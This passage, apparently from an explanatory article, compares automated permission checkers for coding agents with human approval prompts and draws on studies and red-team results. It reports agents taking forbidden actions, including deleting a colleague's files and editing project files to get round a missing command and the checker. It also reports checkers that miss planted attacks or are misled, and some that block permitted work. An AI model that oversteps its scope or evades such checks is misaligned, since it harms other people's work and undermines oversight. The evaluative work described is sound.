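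*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 actions at OpenAI to illustrate how automated review reduces requests for human approval. Of these actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Manual approval would have required a prompt for each of the other 720, but the automated reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

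A 99% approval rate is no better evidence of careful review when it comes from a program than when it comes from a person. It is more useful to know that the automated reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Such checkers can also be attacked, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead this one.

### Evidence from real sessions and red-teaming

Like the tester experiment, Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions favours auto mode. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm with a severity of 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted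 as serious.

The comparison depends on how the safety systems chose the sessions. If each mode had 10,000 sessions and 20 of them caused serious unrequested harm, the two modes would be equally safe. But if the systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The bias could also run the other way, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode.

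The grading is also a weakness. In March, Anthropic found that most of the classifier's misses came from misreading what the user had consented to. The grading model had to make a similar judgement, and if it interpreted requests just as generously, it would have counted some of the classifier's mistakes as actions the user had asked for.

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

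This is stronger evidence than the flagged sessions, because Apollo knew which actions were attacks and Anthropic could not tune the classifier to the unseen ones. But a classifier can catch more attacks by blocking more actions overall, and Anthropic didn't report how many harmless actions the new version blocked.

Another test had a better result but reveals less about the classifier. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try to redirect three Claude models with planted instructions, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded in auto mode. But even without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

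### Error rates on ambiguous requests

The figures Anthropic published in March 2026 are less favorable. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

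In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning a force-push.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. Some are as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, they defined which items the agent was allowed to change.

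The agent attempted 142 forbidden changes, and 115 of them (81.0%) went ahead. The classifier never reviewed 51 of these because the agent made them by editing project files, which auto mode allows without a check. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the list of files directly. The classifier reviewed the other 91 forbidden changes and let 64 (70.3%) through. It also blocked 22 of the 69 permitted changes it reviewed (31.9%).

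These rates are compatible with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side, so their test concentrates on the hardest cases. It also had no human comparison, and a tired developer might have approved just as many of the forbidden changes.

In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions its own agent proposed, Codex's approved 93%, and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

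But in 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say to delete only her own, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well. Yang and colleagues then added a short statement of what the agent was allowed to change and had the checkers judge the recorded actions again.

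| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 54% because the checker didn't always give the same answer to the same action.)

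Stating the limits worked better than using a stronger checking model from the same company. Codex's usual checking model approved 77 of 84 forbidden actions on a second attempt, and the stronger one approved 82. When the agents restarted the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. But those limits came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user's rules would have gaps.

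### Learning from a person's past choices

A permission assistant could infer rules from a user's earlier decisions, so the user would not have to write them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each request, participants chose whether the assistant could share their data and whether it should ask again next time. The researchers then built a program that predicted people's choices from their own earlier choices and those of similar participants.

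It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% when it answered only the cases it was most confident about. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for the person, but decisions from one to four earlier queries improved it by 10.8%, so a new user could avoid a long series of prompts.

However, accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, and they often overshared, so an assistant that learned their choices perfectly would overshare too. At least once, 97% of participants shared data that a task didn't need. When they wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time.

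Approvals that people give out of habit would be even worse training data. If a developer approves 97 of 100 prompts without reading them, a program that approves everything will match 97% of her decisions, but it will also approve every dangerous command. Wu and colleagues' participants probably took more care than someone clicking through prompts at work, because they knew they were teaching an assistant and the researchers had asked about their privacy concerns beforehand.

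Planted tests could supply better examples, because their correct answers are known. Alternatively, an assistant could learn only from decisions the user had time to explain. Either source would produce far fewer examples than a log of clicks.

### A tireless check or an inattentive person

The case for replacing the prompt rests on how people behave when they answer it all day. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Trębacz and colleagues add that frequent prompts make people less safe in other ways. Some users switch to full access, and a sizable minority at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Even Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts.

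Anthropic's March post describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for someone who has switched prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Hurried meeting hosts are probably closer to the first group, while a security office that handles two applications a week could well belong to the second.

One objection is that automated review moves authority from the user to the vendor. Anthropic writes the classifier's fixed instructions and decides how cautious it should be. In the March tests, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of real cases of the agent going too far and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. This may be a sensible trade for most developers, but Anthropic made it for them, and it has a commercial reason to keep interruptions low, since it advertises that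 auto-mode users at business customers produce about 25% more code changes.

Vendors also designed the old prompts, though, and nobody could inspect a user's reasons for clicking "yes". Automated rules are easier to examine. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy, and Claude Code can print its current rules. An organisation can add its own rules, although in Claude Code an employee's exception can override some of the organisation's classifier rules.

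Critics also worry that the checker will share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both use models from the same company. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen Code used the same model for the agent and the checker. If the agent takes "clean up" to include a colleague's files, a checker built on the same model may well do the same. Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the checker should help a little, since they can't then influence its decision.

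Some blind spots come from missing information, so a different model would have them too. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to run a deployment tool that also overwrote part of the project's source code. Auto mode allowed the command, which the user had requested, and a person would probably have approved it too. The paper's alternative system first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. That report was enough for the reviewer to block the command. The median decision took 3.2 seconds.

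The most important objection for shared spaces is that the classifier evaluates an action by what its own user wants. A block on interfering with other people's work offers little protection if the user can clear it by explicitly asking for the action, because she can then cancel a colleague's job without the colleague having a say.

Codex's reviewer has a related weakness. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them, usually reasoning that the effects were small or reversible. That reasoning might satisfy the user, but a colleague whose files were at risk could reasonably object that the user had no right to risk them.

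A human host can ignore other people's interests too, but she can also take ten seconds to ask the room whether anyone minds a notetaker. An automated lobby could enforce whatever the participants had agreed beforehand, and could poll them as they arrived. But it couldn't determine from the host's instructions alone what her guests would accept.

A classifier would also have less information in a lobby, where it might see only a name, than in a coding session, where it reads the exact command.

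### What people would still decide

Both sides leave the rules to people. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that human effort does the most good here, since a short statement of limits prevented far more mistakes than a stronger model did. Anthropic advises users to describe their trusted systems as they would to a new engineer. Claude Code can also draft these descriptions, but the user has to accept or discard the whole draft, so a careless click could approve a dozen rules at once. The people affected should agree on the rules for a shared space. A project team might let outside notetakers into planning meetings if all participants consent, but ban them from discussions about staff.

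People also decide on exceptions. A Claude Code user can mark a blocked action for another try. Codex limits an exception to one retry, which keeps it from becoming a standing rule. A meeting program could similarly let a host admit a banned notetaker to one call without approving it for the whole series.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and an "ask" rule can guarantee them the chance. In a workspace, the equivalent rule would send any agent's request for access to everyone's files to a named person. Automation can make her job easier by removing the routine cases. Suppose ten of 10,000 requests are unwelcome, and an automated check refers 200 to her, including nine of the ten, while the tenth gets in without her seeing it. About one in 22 of the requests she sees is then unwelcome, instead of one in 1,000, so she has much more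 reason to look closely.

Filtering doesn't guarantee that people will look closely at the requests that reach them. In Yan's experiment, people still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. The fallback in Claude Code has a similar problem, because after three blocks the decision goes to someone who may have been doing other work for an hour. That person would need to see what the agent had tried and why the classifier had stopped it, as well as the next command.

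Appeals are the least developed part of these systems. In both products, only the user can contest a refusal, and she wants the work to go ahead. That makes sense on her own computer. In a shared space, the other members should be able to challenge an admission, just as a sponsor can appeal a refusal.
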